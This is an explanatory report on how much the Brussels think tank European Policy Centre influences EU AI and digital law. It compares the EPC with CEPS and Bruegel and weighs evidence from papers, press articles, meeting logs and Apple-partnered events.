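# The European Policy Centre's influence on EU AI and digital policy

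## What the European Policy Centre is and how a think tank can affect EU law

The European Policy Centre (EPC) is a think tank in Brussels, an organisation that researches public policy and tries to inform or change it. It focuses on the European Union, and it publishes papers, comments in the press and holds policy dialogues, where invited speakers, often officials or members of the European Parliament (MEPs), discuss a policy question before an audience. Its declared mission is to foster European integration through analysis and debate, and to support and challenge EU decision-makers. It is therefore not neutral on European integration, the largest question in its field. In January 2009 it joined the European Commission's voluntary register of interest representatives, the forerunner of today's Transparency Register, the EU's public database of organisations that seek to influence its institutions.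 The centre still states on its *Financing* page that the only interest it represents is European integration.

The European Policy Centre (EPC) dates its launch to 1996, while other accounts give 1997. It has been an international non-profit association under Belgian law since 2003. Its income in 2025 was about €5.8 million. Its *Annual Report 2024* lists a team of 52, plus 19 senior advisers and 15 academic fellows, and reports 132 publications and 201 events that year.

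The European Policy Centre has more than 350 member organisations. According to the World Economic Forum's *European Policy Centre (EPC)* page, they include companies, business federations, trade unions, diplomatic missions, local and regional bodies, NGOs, foundations and religious organisations. Members can therefore have opposed interests in the same digital law, and it is hard to predict what the centre will publish from its membership alone.

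### Who runs it, and who works on AI

Fabian Zuleeg, an economist, has been chief executive of the European Policy Centre (EPC) since October 2013, according to his EPC profile. Brigid Laffan is president, although a caption on the EPC homepage still names Herman Van Rompuy, the former president of the European Council, in that role. Declan Kelleher, a former Irish ambassador to the EU, chairs the governing board, which oversees Zuleeg and answers to the general assembly.

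The research staff work in seven programmes, none of which is devoted solely to technology. The Europe's Political Economy programme, headed by Georg Riekeles, handles most digital policy. The European Policy Centre's *Europe's Political Economy* page lists digital policy with economic governance, the single market, industry, energy, trade and economic security, and names the supply chains for AI, semiconductors and quantum technology as priorities. AI also comes up in the Health and Societal Resilience programme under Elizabeth Kuiper. In 2024 Kuiper's programme was called Social Europe and Well-being, and the European Policy Centre (2024) published a policy brief in that series on the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence.

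The centre's digital policy staff have changed since then. Giulia Torchio led its work on digital policy in 2024, including the implementation of the AI Act, but the European Policy Centre's *Giulia Torchio* profile is now on the organisation's archived website. In 2026, two analysts cover much of the subject. Varg Folkman, a former competition reporter at Politico, covers digital infrastructure and competition policy, according to the European Policy Centre's *Varg Folkman* profile. Samuel Goodger works on AI, public health and education in Kuiper's programme. He joined as a Talos AI Fellow, through a scheme for people starting careers in European AI policy, according to the European Policy Centre's *Samuel Goodger* profile. Contributor notes in the May issue of the European Policy Centre's *Brussels Economic Security Review* (2026) confirm the posts of Riekeles, Kuiper and Folkman. The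 European Policy Centre's staff list, *The EPC team*, also includes a senior fellow for technology policy and senior advisers on the digital agenda and on cybersecurity.

Riekeles used to work in the institutions that the centre now tries to inform. According to the European Policy Centre's profile *Georg Riekeles*, he worked on digital and single market reforms from 2010 to 2014 in the private office of Michel Barnier, then a European commissioner, and later advised Barnier during the Brexit negotiations. Such a career brings contacts and knowledge of procedure, but it does not show that any particular official has followed his advice.

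### The EPC among Brussels think tanks

The most recent overview of the field is *Think tanks in Brussels* (Blum, 2026), a paper for the High Commission for Strategy and Planning, a French government advisory body. The Transparency Register lists about 700 think tanks in contact with the European Commission, around a hundred of them based in Brussels. Blum estimates that only a few dozen of these work directly with the EU institutions, and his study covers about twenty with annual budgets above €500,000. They compete for attention with consultancies, NGOs, trade unions, business federations and the institutions' own experts. The Commission's Joint Research Centre alone employs about 2,800 people, more than fifty times the size of the EPC's team.

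This report compares the EPC with two other think tanks, the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS) and Bruegel. CEPS dates from 1983, and Blum links its origin to the building of the single market. Its research unit for global governance, regulation, innovation and the digital economy gives it a permanent unit for work on AI and platform rules, which the EPC lacks. The French economists Jean Pisani-Ferry and Nicolas Véron founded Bruegel in 2005, and it built its reputation on macroeconomic policy during the eurozone crisis. Bruegel's *Artificial intelligence* page shows that it now covers AI several times a month, on subjects from computing capacity to the supervision of AI products already on the market.

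Blum also sorts think tanks by audience. He says CEPS and the EPC seek above all to be heard by the Commission, while the Brussels Institute for Geopolitics focuses more on the Council of the EU, where national ministers sit, and the foundations of the European political parties focus more on Parliament. He gives no count of meetings or papers to support this division, and the EPC's activities extend beyond the Commission. In 2024, its migration team presented recommendations to two working parties of the Council. Blum's judgement is still plausible as a description of where the EPC concentrates its effort. His recommendations are for France, which he wants to fund Brussels research more strategically and use it more.

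Blum finds that the think tanks are divided on digital regulation much as they are on the Commission's wider drive to simplify EU law. A few firmly oppose simplification, another minority supports it, and the rest take positions in between.

### The digital laws at issue

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. It bans a few uses of AI, places strict requirements on "high-risk" systems such as those that screen job applicants, and sets separate duties for providers of general-purpose models. The voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, remains the main guide to complying with the general-purpose rules. Independent experts drafted it over several rounds, with comments from companies, academics and campaign groups.

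Two older laws deal with online platforms. The Digital Markets Act restricts how the largest platforms, which it calls "gatekeepers", may treat business users and competitors. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to act against illegal content, and the biggest must also assess and reduce the wider risks their services create. Both laws have applied in full since early 2024. The Digital Markets Act has since come up for review. The programme of *Digital Platforms Summit 2026* (2026), organised by the think tank CERRE, paired CERRE's recommendations for the review with a panel that included a Commission competition official.

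The Digital Omnibus is a package of amendments to laws of this kind, which the Commission proposed on 19 November 2025. Skiotytė and Sadauskaitė (2026), in *Possible Overlaps Between Different Legal Acts in the Field of Digital Legislation*, write that it covers data, privacy, cybersecurity and AI, and distinguish the parts that only cut paperwork from those that alter safeguards. One half of the package, on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (July 2026), which also reports that the high-risk duties originally due in August 2026 will now apply from December 2027 and August 2028. The other half was still a proposal in June, when Renaissance Numérique's *Rethinking the Digital Omnibus* (2026) treated the two separately.

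Opinions differ on the AI half of the omnibus package. *The Omnibus AI package weakens EU artificial intelligence regulation* (Wójtowicz, 2026) describes it as part of a broader deregulatory turn in EU economic policy that began with two reports the Commission had requested from the former Italian prime ministers Mario Draghi and Enrico Letta. The amendment loosened the AI Act but also banned AI "nudification" apps, which make fake nude images of people.

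### From proposal to application

Almost every EU law begins with the Commission, which alone has the right to propose one. Parliament and the Council then each work out amendments, and the law passes only if both accept the same text. They usually settle their differences in trilogues, which are closed negotiations that the Commission also attends. To implement an adopted law, the Commission issues guidelines and detailed rules, standards bodies write technical standards, and national authorities enforce the law.

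The AI half of the Omnibus went through these steps in about eight months, from proposal to entry into force, compared with more than three years for the AI Act. Niestadt (2026), of Parliament's research service, reported in February that the Council had agreed its position, that Parliament was due to vote on its own position in March, and that trilogues could follow. Parliament adopted the law in June (The Good Lobby, 2026). A think tank that needs half a year to research and publish a study could have contributed to the AI Act at several points, but to the Omnibus only once or perhaps twice.

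Outside experts have the most room to influence a law before the Commission has drafted it. The Commission's "Better Regulation" procedure calls for consultation before a proposal and for evaluation before and after, so a think tank can submit evidence formally. Think tanks also have informal access. Blum writes that Björn Seibert, chief of staff to the Commission's president, often met think tank members during the last term and gathered them before the annual State of the Union speech. An idea included in a report such as Draghi's may also reach the Commission under a former prime minister's name.

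This stage can involve fewer formal steps than usual. Francine Cunningham of the law firm Bird & Bird told Euronews (2025) that the Omnibus bypassed the impact assessments and consultations that normally precede a proposal. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026) similarly criticises the proposals for lacking a comprehensive assessment of their likely effects. Without formal consultation, private contact with officials probably matters more, which benefits organisations that already have it.

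Once a proposal is public, think tanks shift their work to Parliament and the Council. MEPs with small staffs need arguments, and sometimes wording, for their amendments. Parliament's committees also commission research, such as the study by Skiotytė and Sadauskaitė, which the internal market committee requested. Some experts hold standing positions. Andrea Renda of CEPS, for example, sits on the international advisory board of Parliament's panel on science and technology. Blum thinks the Council has less research capacity than the Commission or Parliament, and he would like think tanks to do more for it. Outsiders have the least influence in trilogues, because the talks are closed and the drafts change fast.

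Implementation gets less press coverage, but much is still undecided at that stage. Under the AI Act, a company's obligations depend heavily on standards and guidance that did not exist when the law passed. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026) lists delays in naming national authorities and in preparing the standards and compliance tools for high-risk systems. An analyst who follows this work may have more influence over what a firm must do than one who commented on the original bill. Evaluation and review later reopen the law, and the cycle starts again.

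### Access, uptake and effect

People who discuss think tanks treat three different things as influence: access, uptake and effect. Access is contact with decision-makers, such as a meeting or a shared panel, whatever the result. Uptake is an institution's visible use of a think tank's idea, such as a citation or matching text in a law. An effect is a change in a decision that would not have happened without the think tank.

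In a hypothetical case, an EPC analyst writes a paper proposing to exempt firms with fewer than 50 employees from a reporting duty under an AI law. The analyst gains access in March by presenting the paper to a Commission official over coffee. The paper achieves uptake in November, when the Commission publishes a proposal with an exemption for firms of that size and an accompanying document cites the paper.

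The meeting does not establish the uptake, because officials hear from many people and forget most of what they hear. This official might also have found the paper through a search engine without ever meeting the analyst. The citation does not establish an effect either. Suppose a federation of small businesses had asked for the same exemption, two governments had backed it, and the official had a draft with the number 50 in it by February. The paper would then have given the Commission a respectable reference for something it was going to do anyway. Showing an effect would require evidence of what the Commission would have proposed otherwise, such as a dated earlier draft without the exemption or an official's account of why it was included.

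The three also need not occur in sequence. An analyst may privately persuade an official to leave out a bad clause, and because the clause never appears, nobody outside will see any uptake. Public evidence can therefore understate a think tank's effect as well as overstate it.

The EPC does not distinguish between these terms when it describes its own work. In its 2024 annual report, it says that a paper on mid-sized companies, which it wrote with the European Investment Bank, had "a significant impact", and describes the paper as the basis for recommendations in the Draghi report and for new Commission proposals. A matching passage in the Draghi report would count as uptake, which is valuable, but the annual report does not address whether the Commission would have left its policy unchanged without the paper.

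Blum considers think tanks' influence hard to measure for reasons beyond this problem of cause. Think tanks target different audiences, so a measure suited to one focused on the Commission will undervalue one that works through the Council. Their political positions are hard to score objectively because researchers often think independently of the institution that employs them. Contact with decision-makers may be easier to measure, he suggests, but the Transparency Register captures only part of it. Even a complete register would record access rather than influence.

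## What its publications and press coverage show

The EPC's publications are the easiest part of its work to check, because each has a date and most make specific demands that a reader can compare with what the EU institutions did next. The comparison depends on which papers one picks, and the EPC publishes on many subjects. The eight pieces discussed below are a selection of those on AI or technology platforms that appeared between June 2024 and September 2026. The EPC regularly notes that a paper reflects only its authors' views, so its "position" on AI is the sum of what its analysts have written.

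### What EPC analysts have argued

In *Going beyond the AI Act*, Grossi, Torchio and Técourt (2024) treated the AI Act as settled and asked what else Europe needed to compete. They pointed to low investment, a shortage of skilled workers, and dependence on foreign chips and cloud computing. They also defended the Act's duties for general-purpose models on economic grounds, because most European firms will build their products on models made elsewhere, and rules that bind the models' developers therefore put much of the cost outside Europe. Their 13 recommendations included a European cloud, research grants for small language models, and an extension of the Digital Markets Act to foreign cloud providers and possibly AI providers. Google, one of those cloud providers, supported the project behind the paper.

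The European Policy Centre's tone sharpened when Donald Trump returned to the White House. In January 2025 it published *European sovereignty and the empire of technology*, a commentary on Elon Musk's interventions in European politics that called for fines and even bans for platforms that keep breaking the law. A longer paper, *Doubling down, not backing down*, followed in February. Riekeles wrote it with Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, and Pencho Kuzev of the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation close to the Christian Democrats.

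Von Thun, Riekeles and Kuzev argued that 15 years of cautious enforcement had failed, because the largest technology companies treat fines as a cost of doing business. They proposed three tougher tools:

- Suspending a platform's service in the EU. The Digital Services Act already allows this temporarily, by order of a national judicial authority, but only for infringements that involve a criminal offence threatening life or safety. The authors wanted to add permanent bans for platforms that engage in election interference, espionage or foreign propaganda.
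- Breaking up companies. EU competition law permits this, but the Commission has rarely tried it, and the Digital Markets Act keeps it as a last resort. The authors wanted to lower that bar.
- Using the anti-coercion instrument, a 2023 law that lets the EU answer economic pressure from another country with trade restrictions. The authors suggested targets such as Tesla cars, Starlink equipment and public contracts for American cloud providers.

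They also proposed six changes to how the EU organises enforcement, including a special committee in Parliament and new levies on technology companies to pay for supervision. One of the six would create formal structures for the Commission and Council to consult civil society, including think tanks. The EPC would gain access from that reform, so on this point its analyst was also arguing for his employer's interests.

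The Commission presented its AI Continent Action Plan, a strategy for computing capacity, data, skills and adoption, on 9 April 2025. Torchio (2025) responded the next day in *A first look at the EU's AI Continent Action Plan*. She called the plan a step in the right direction but doubted its funding, since only 10% of the €200 billion investment initiative was new money. She also feared that the promised simplification could turn into deregulation before the AI Act had fully applied. Such commentary helps journalists and officials quickly put a new document in context, but it comes too late to change the document.

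The EPC's most data-heavy AI paper of 2026, *Fostering AI resilience in the EU labour market* (Goodger, Valetto and Kuiper, 2026), uses survey data from 26 member states, with about 700,000 observations. It scores occupations by how far AI can do the work and whether AI is more likely to assist or replace the worker. Greece and Italy are among the worst placed, with 34% and 32% of their workers in jobs likely to suffer, against 19% in jobs likely to benefit. The first of the paper's seven recommendations concerns the Quality Jobs Act, which the Commission planned to propose in the second half of 2026. The paper calls for employers to assess how AI affects workloads and job design, while the Commission's roadmap concentrated on enforcing existing protections. The paper was published in March, early enough for officials to use in drafting.

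In September 2026, Kuiper wrote about AI again in *State of the European Union 2026* (Riekeles, Greubel and colleagues, 2026), a set of previews of the Commission president's annual speech. She wrote that Brussels had focused on AI's risks and adoption and largely overlooked its effects on jobs and income security. She added that simplifying the rules must not weaken AI literacy, the knowledge people need to use these systems sensibly. The AI half of the Digital Omnibus had already been in force for six weeks, so her warning could affect only how the EU applies the amended law and any later changes.

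### The brief on the Code of Practice

In *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, Torchio and Goodger (2025) made demands specific enough to check one by one. They first traced the Code of Practice through its four drafts. Much of the dispute concerned "systemic risks", the large-scale dangers that the most capable models may pose, such as help with building weapons. The first draft listed six such risks. The second split the risks into two tiers, with nuclear risks and loss of oversight in the upper tier and threats to fundamental rights among the "additional risks for consideration". Critics objected that this made it optional to consider serious harms such as large-scale discrimination. The third draft reworded the two tiers but kept them, and made concessions to AI companies on copyright.

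Torchio and Goodger welcomed the removal of the tiers from the final text of 10 July 2025. They also approved of its requirement that outside evaluators assess new models with systemic risk, unless the models are similarly safe to ones that already comply. But the drafters had removed the protection for whistleblowers, and companies had to give regulators their full safety reports only when they released a model. Torchio and Goodger concluded that the Code was "an acceptable compromise" and a first step.

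They were similarly lenient about the drafting process, which had involved nearly 1,000 participants, and judged that the Commission had mostly managed it skilfully. Yet they reported complaints that the Commission had become less open in the last months, and cited the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory on the industry's privileged access to meetings. They also noted that the process had led to accusations of regulatory capture.

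They made five recommendations:

1. Companies should send interim safety reports to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises general-purpose models, before they release a model. The Code should also restore whistleblower protection. Otherwise regulators may learn of a dangerous capability only when the public already has access to it.
2. The list of systemic risks should grow to include further threats to fundamental rights, such as discrimination.
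3. The copyright measures should reach beyond web crawling, the automated copying of web pages. Developers also obtain training data from live data streams and connected devices, which the measures do not cover.
4. The Commission should set rules for how it drafts codes of practice, with more transparency and fairer representation. EU law does not regulate the drafting of such codes, so the Commission has wide discretion.
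5. The AI Office should hire more people, especially technical experts. The authors compared it with the UK AI Security Institute, which had 250 employees.

The brief appeared on 23 September 2025, 75 days after the final Code, so it could not have shaped that text, though its authors may have spoken to the drafters earlier. They wrote it for the Code's next review, due by 2027, and its first three recommendations are addressed to the people who will carry out that review. If the revised Code requires reports before release, or covers data from connected devices, it would match the brief in a way worth investigating.

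The other two do not depend on the review. For the fourth, Torchio and Goodger named the next code, on transparent AI systems, as a test of whether the Commission had improved its procedure. The fifth is partly linked to later events. Eight weeks after the brief, the Commission published its Omnibus proposal, which, according to the law firm CMS, would significantly increase the AI Office's authority. Wider powers strengthen the case for more staff, but the brief had asked for the staff and not the powers. The Commission must also have prepared most of the proposal before the brief came out.

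The note credits experts from Pour Demain and the Future of Life Institute with "valuable contributions", without specifying who contributed what. Both are non-profit organisations that work on the risks of advanced AI and take part in the same policy debates. If the AI Office does require earlier safety reports, it will be harder to attribute the change to the EPC, because officials may have heard the idea from either organisation directly. The acknowledgement is to the EPC's credit, since many think tank papers draw on outside advice without naming it.

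Goodger and colleagues cite the brief in their 2026 paper on jobs, but this is a self-citation, so it does not count as uptake.

### Riekeles in the Guardian

Riekeles took the EPC's arguments on technology to a much wider readership in June 2022, when he wrote in the Guardian about how technology companies lobby the EU. According to a later EPC summary, he thought the industry's lobbyists had "insidiously" gained a hold over the people who make and debate EU policy. The charge bears on his own employer, which takes money from technology companies. Research by the political scientists Kausche and Weiss gives his wider concern some support. They argue that large platforms quietly shaped the options policymakers considered for the Digital Services Act, and that the law, meant to constrain the platforms, ended up confirming their position as gatekeepers of the internet.

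Riekeles wrote his second article, *The EU has let US tech giants run riot*, with Johnny Ryan, who directs the Enforce unit of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties. Working from leaked documents, Riekeles and Ryan (2025) argued that the Commission was about to weaken the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, when it should have been enforcing it. The Guardian published the article on 12 November 2025, a week before the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, and the EPC reposted it six days later.

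Riekeles and Ryan base their case on a GDPR principle called purpose limitation, under which a company that collects personal data for one purpose may not automatically use it for an unrelated one. They say that Meta breaks this rule when it uses information people gave to one service to strengthen another, such as targeted advertising. A company can use data this way to extend its dominance from one market to the next. They argue that strict enforcement would prevent this and effectively break up the American giants, which would leave room for European competitors. Weakening the rules for AI training would have the opposite effect, because it would legalise the data that the largest firms have already accumulated. Riekeles and Ryan wanted the EU to press Ireland, where most of these firms have their European headquarters, through a vote of the European Data Protection Board.

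The paper's argument about data is stronger than some of its evidence. The paper cites the success of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, to show that strict rules do not hold back innovation. One company's success does not prove this, since DeepSeek might have done better under looser rules. The Commission described its plan as "simplification, not deregulation".

The proposal of 19 November contained changes of the kind the article had warned about. According to Lawfare, a US publication on law and security, it would create a new exemption making it easier to use sensitive personal data in AI systems. The article evidently did not stop the Commission. Finding out whether it led to smaller changes would require comparing the leaked draft with the published proposal clause by clause, then asking officials who or what had prompted each difference.

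Counts of press mentions are less informative than the articles themselves. The European Policy Centre's website advertises 3,310 mentions, in outlets from Politico to the New York Times, but doesn't state the period, so the figure cannot be ranked against the more than 1,470 that CEPS counted in 2025. Both totals also cover every subject on which the think tanks comment, so a quotation about Ukraine counts as much as one about AI. A quotation shows that a journalist thought an analyst worth hearing, whereas Riekeles chose the subject and argument of his opinion article himself. Neither shows that an institution took up the ideas, although officials and MEPs do read newspapers.

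The EPC also receives praise from politicians. In *Holiday message from EPC's management team*, Zuleeg quotes Teresa Ribera, an executive vice-president of the Commission, on the value of think tanks like the EPC in holding institutions to account. Her praise shows high-level goodwill but refers to no particular paper. In its 2024 annual report, the EPC makes an equally general claim, that it "contributed to defining Europe's role" in managing AI, which is too broad to check.

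### How CEPS and Bruegel reach the institutions

CEPS has a more direct route to influence, because the EU institutions often pay it to study questions they have to decide. Its project list includes a study to support the impact assessment of regulatory requirements for AI, in which the Commission analysed costs and benefits before proposing the AI Act. CEPS has done similar work on cybersecurity and copyright, and it lists more than 20 experts on AI, digitalisation and innovation. Officials will normally make some use of a study they commissioned.

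Commissioned work is limited evidence of influence because the client sets the questions and often the options to compare, and may already prefer one of them. A study can change that preference or supply figures for a choice the client has already made.

CEPS also has Andrea Renda, its director of research. Euractiv's podcast *The Tech Brief* introduced him as someone who had worked on the AI Act since its conception and had advised EU policymakers during the negotiations. He was also taking part in EU–US discussions on a code of conduct for AI. An adviser in that position can comment on a draft while officials are still changing it.

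CEPS's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) records that the Commission's industry department explicitly mentioned Renda's work on "quantum policymaking" in a blueprint for industrial policy at the end of 2025. Despite its name, quantum policymaking is a general method of making policy that combines foresight, the weighing of several criteria together, and rules that adapt over time. The Commission clearly took up CEPS's work here, but it wasn't advice on AI. CEPS is also more cautious than the EPC about what such cases prove. It calls the measurement of impact "the holy grail" for think tanks and concedes that a direct causal link between a published idea and a law is elusive.

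EPC analysts, including Torchio, also wrote a 2025 report for the Commission on the future of work. But CEPS has done far more research for the Commission on digital policy, over many years, and it helped prepare the AI Act at a stage when outside evidence can have the most influence.

Bruegel relies more on independent economic analysis. On 8 December 2025, 19 days after the Omnibus proposal, it published *The European Union needs more than the digital omnibus*, on a problem in the EU's data laws. When a farmer drives a connected tractor, the farmer and the manufacturer both help to create the data, and both want rights over it. The Data Act, an EU law on data sharing, gives those rights to the manufacturer, while plans for a shared European store of farm data would give farmers exclusive control over price and conditions. Bruegel objects that exclusive rights waste much of the data's value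 to society, and points to the GDPR and the EU's health data rules, which give partial rights to everyone involved. Unlike Riekeles's article, the paper offers officials a way to think about a design problem, which would be useful whether they favoured looser or stricter rules.

Bruegel also questioned the EU's main goal in AI in *Europe's artificial intelligence strategy should be built on European strengths* (2026), arguing that Europe has more to gain from sound regulation and from adopting the best AI available anywhere than from developing its own. Torchio had welcomed an action plan that aimed to build European alternatives to American and Chinese models. Because the think tanks disagree, almost any decision the Commission takes will match the advice of one of them.

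### Why agreement does not prove effect

If Parliament and the Council remove the GDPR changes from the half of the Omnibus that was still under negotiation in June 2026, it would be hard to assign credit. The final law would match the position of Riekeles and Ryan, but many others also objected, and the changes might well have been removed without the Guardian article. On the day of the proposal, Euronews reported that many MEPs of the left and centre had already announced their opposition. European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups, objected the same day in *Commission's Digital Omnibus is a major rollback of EU digital protections* (2025). The Jacques Delors Centre warned in March 2026 that the package could weaken safeguards for fundamental rights and invite legal challenges.

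Think tanks also take ideas from the EU institutions. Consultation and transparency rules now protect platform workers, such as delivery riders, from management by algorithm. Goodger and colleagues recommend extending these rules to all sectors, and say they are building on a report that Parliament adopted in late 2025. If the Quality Jobs Act contains such a rule, its wording may resemble the EPC paper because both drew on Parliament. Bruegel's influence is hard to judge for the same reason. The Commission issued a strategy for industrial adoption of AI in 2025, before Bruegel argued for putting adoption first, so a further shift in that direction might not reflect Bruegel's influence.

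Unusual recommendations are better tests of influence than popular ones. Almost everyone who wants the AI Act enforced wants a larger AI Office, so if the Commission added posts there, it would be hard to tell who had persuaded it. Extending the Code's copyright measures to data from connected devices is a narrower request. If the revised Code included this extension, and officials cited Torchio and Goodger or recalled reading them, the case for their influence would be much stronger.

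## What records of meetings and events show

The European Commission publishes records of some of its officials' meetings with outside organisations, and the EPC names the speakers when it advertises its events. Both records are evidence of access, but they miss much of it. LobbyFacts, a website that republishes official lobbying data, counted 56 meetings between the EPC and senior Commission officials from November 2014 to 19 September 2021. The EPC held 201 events in 2024 alone, so much of its contact with decision-makers probably happens at events rather than in logged meetings.

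### How a policy dialogue works

On 14 May 2025 the EPC held a policy dialogue on AI in healthcare at its conference centre in Brussels, moderated by Elizabeth Kuiper. The European Policy Centre's *AI in health* (2025) lists six speakers, two of them from the Commission. Fulvia Raffaelli headed the digital health unit in the health department, and Kyriacos Hatzaras was a programme officer for eHealth in the department for digital policy. The other four came from the EU's supercomputing body, the innovation network EIT Health, an association of research universities, and Johnson & Johnson, which sent its head of data strategy for Europe, the Middle East and Africa.

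A panel like this gives a company time with officials who work on its field, in front of an audience and without having to request a meeting. The officials hear from a manufacturer and a university association in the same session, which is more balanced than meeting only the manufacturer.

Many of these events have partners, outside organisations that fund or co-host them. A partner that chooses the subject and the panel gains much more than one that only pays for the room and the coffee. In its announcements for two 2021 events with Apple, the EPC named the company as partner but did not state how much it paid or who chose the speakers.

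The first Apple event was open only to people the EPC had invited, while anyone could email a member of staff to ask for a place at the second. Both took place under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. Officials can speak more freely under this rule, but outsiders cannot check what a company told officials.

### Comparing the meeting counts

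CEPS has more registered meetings than the EPC. LobbyFacts' *Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS)* lists 66, the first in December 2014 and the last in March 2020. The EPC's count of 56 runs 18 months longer, to September 2021, so the totals aren't directly comparable, but the EPC had at most 56 meetings by March 2020, when CEPS already had 66. Both counts cover the same ranks, because they date from a time when the Commission published only the meetings of commissioners, their private offices and its directors-general.

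CEPS's lead is less significant than it seems because its list includes many entries that few people would call meetings. About 15 of the 66 entries are officials' appearances at conferences, seminars and similar events. When Phil Hogan, then the agriculture commissioner, spoke at a CEPS breakfast in November 2018, the Commission recorded it twice. Ilze Juhansone, of the Commission's secretariat-general, met CEPS in October 2019 to discuss whether she would take part in its Ideas Lab conference the following March. Her participation added a second entry.

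Meetings of very different value also count the same. On 6 November 2017 Michel Barnier, then the EU's Brexit negotiator, met 14 think tanks and institutes together, including CEPS, Bruegel and the EPC. That meeting adds one to each organisation's total, just as a private meeting with a commissioner would.

About eight of CEPS's entries concern digital policy, including copyright and the GDPR, but only one is expressly about AI. It records a meeting on 11 October 2018 between CEPS and Daniel Braun, from the private office of the justice commissioner, Věra Jourová, about CEPS's task force on artificial intelligence. The Commission proposed the AI Act two and a half years later, so CEPS had access while officials' views were still forming. The entry lists only the date, place, subject and Braun's name, which is not enough to show whether the Commission took up CEPS's ideas.

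The register's figures for lobbying staff are even less comparable. The EPC declared 45 people for 2020, equivalent to 33.5 full-time posts, and costs of at least €2.5 million. CEPS declared one person and €1.125 million for 2017. LobbyFacts warns that the EPC's numbers are so high that it may have over-declared. Rather than running a huge lobbying operation, the EPC more likely counted most of its staff, including researchers, while CEPS read the same form far more narrowly.

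### What the logs leave out

In December 2024 the Commission extended the duty to publish meetings to all its managers, which added about 1,100 officials. Kergueno (2025), writing for the campaign group Transparency International EU in *New data, more corporate access*, counted 5,813 meetings in the first four months of data, compared with 2,183 in a similar period of the previous Commission's term. If the EPC's total has jumped since December 2024, the main reason may be that more officials now report whom they meet.

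Kergueno found 492 meetings that mentioned digital issues, including the AI Act and enforcement of the Digital Services Act. The subjects of meetings have become harder to trace because the Commission stopped sorting meetings by topic in 2024. He also found that only 16% of the meetings were with civil society representatives, an imbalance he criticises.

The wider rule still omits staff below management level, who often write the first draft of a document. At the dialogue on AI in healthcare, the rule would have covered Raffaelli, a head of unit, but apparently not Hatzaras. Parliament relies on MEPs to publish their own meetings, so a gap in an MEP's list may mean that there was no meeting or that nobody recorded it.

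Neither institution's log covers conversations at events, such as a chat after a panel, because officials and MEPs record meetings they have arranged. When an official does log a speech at a think tank, as several did for CEPS, the entry appears under the host's name and does not show whether a sponsor's lobbyist was in the audience.

### Two events with Apple

The two Apple events were part of a joint project with the EPC on digital policy and EU–US cooperation. The Commission had proposed the Digital Markets Act in December 2020, and Apple was likely to become one of the gatekeepers the act would restrict.

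The first event, on 16 February 2021, dealt with the aims of the law and the definition of a gatekeeper. According to the European Policy Centre's *Digital Markets Act* (2021), the speakers were:

- Carlos Zorrinho, an MEP
- Michael König, of the Commission's internal market department
- Pedro Rodrigues Duarte, of Portugal's permanent representation to the EU, at a time when Portugal chaired the Council
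- Simonetta Cook, from the private office of Charles Michel, the president of the European Council
- Inge Graef, a competition law scholar at Tilburg University.

Apple was therefore the partner in a closed discussion of the definition that would decide whether the law applied to it. The participants included people from each of the institutions that would negotiate the text. The discussion would not have appeared in the Commission's log, because in 2021 the Commission's disclosure rules did not extend below directors-general. König did not hold that rank, and the rules did not apply to the other speakers.

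The second event, held online on 18 May, was about how the law would affect small firms. The announcement, the European Policy Centre's *How will the Digital Markets Act impact SMEs’ ability to grow* (2021), discloses the partnership with Apple in its first sentence. It gives one sentence to the benefits of regulating large platforms, then focuses on the concerns of small firms and app developers, including a possible "knock-on effect" if the law disrupted the gatekeepers' business models. The effect on small firms was a legitimate question, since many sell through app stores, but it was also the one Apple had most reason to want lawmakers to ask.

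SOMO, a Dutch research group that investigates multinational companies, points out in *Innovation or irrelevance* that the programme for this second event listed no Apple speaker. It did list two groups that receive money from Apple, Allied for Startups and ACT | The App Association, along with an MEP and a representative of Copenhagen Economics, a consultancy that had worked for Google. SOMO suggests that Apple did not need to appear openly when others on the panel could make its case.

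SOMO's case is stronger for the two associations than for the consultancy, Copenhagen Economics. By SOMO's own chronology, Copenhagen Economics published its study for Google in June 2021, a month after the event. The consultants may already have been working on it in May, but Google's interests differed from Apple's, and the study was about a different law, the Digital Services Act.

ACT told SOMO that its sponsors have no input into or authority over its positions, and Allied for Startups also denied that sponsors influence what it says. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank that also takes money from technology companies, objected that critics attack its funding to avoid its arguments. SOMO answers that each group may sincerely believe its own analysis, but companies choose to fund the groups whose analysis suits them. Audiences then hear the same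 view from several apparently separate sources.

That answer persuasively explains why companies spend the money, but it does not establish that Apple chose this panel. SOMO quotes no reply from the EPC in its article. In its standard disclaimer, which accompanies the brief by Torchio and Goodger, the EPC says that financial support does not amount to endorsement of a publication and that supporters are not responsible for how others use it. The disclaimer protects sponsors from association with the EPC's views but does not address who shapes an event.

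The two programmes show that Apple's partnership with the EPC placed it close to people negotiating a law it wanted to change, and that two groups it funded spoke at one of the events, although Apple itself was not on the programme. It is not known whether anyone changed their mind. SOMO notes that the final law contained exceptions to the rules on opening up app stores, for which Apple had lobbied. But Apple also had its own lobbyists, trade associations and consultants working on the law, so there is no good reason to credit an online discussion with those exceptions. By 2025 the EPC's analysts were calling for much tougher enforcement of the same law, so the partnership did not permanently align the EPC with Apple.

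Other think tanks do this too. In September 2021 the Atlantic Council, an American think tank that Apple funds, invited the EU's justice commissioner to an off-the-record dinner discussion with Apple on digital regulation. The Atlantic Council confirmed the event to SOMO and said the aim was to bring together senior policymakers, industry leaders and experts. Large technology companies can get meetings with the Commission without help, but a think tank provides a setting that looks less like lobbying, and sometimes other people to make the argument.

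### British American Tobacco and impact assessment

Unlike the Apple case, an older case can be studied through internal company documents. In *Working the System*, Smith, Fooks and colleagues (2010) reconstructed how British American Tobacco (BAT) campaigned in the 1990s to change how the EU makes laws. They used internal papers that American lawsuits had forced tobacco companies to release. Starting with 22 search terms, they reviewed almost 6,800 documents and found 714 about BAT's attempts to reform European regulation. They checked their findings against press archives, official records and interviews with Commission staff, campaigners and lobbyists, including Stanley Crossick, a founder of the EPC.

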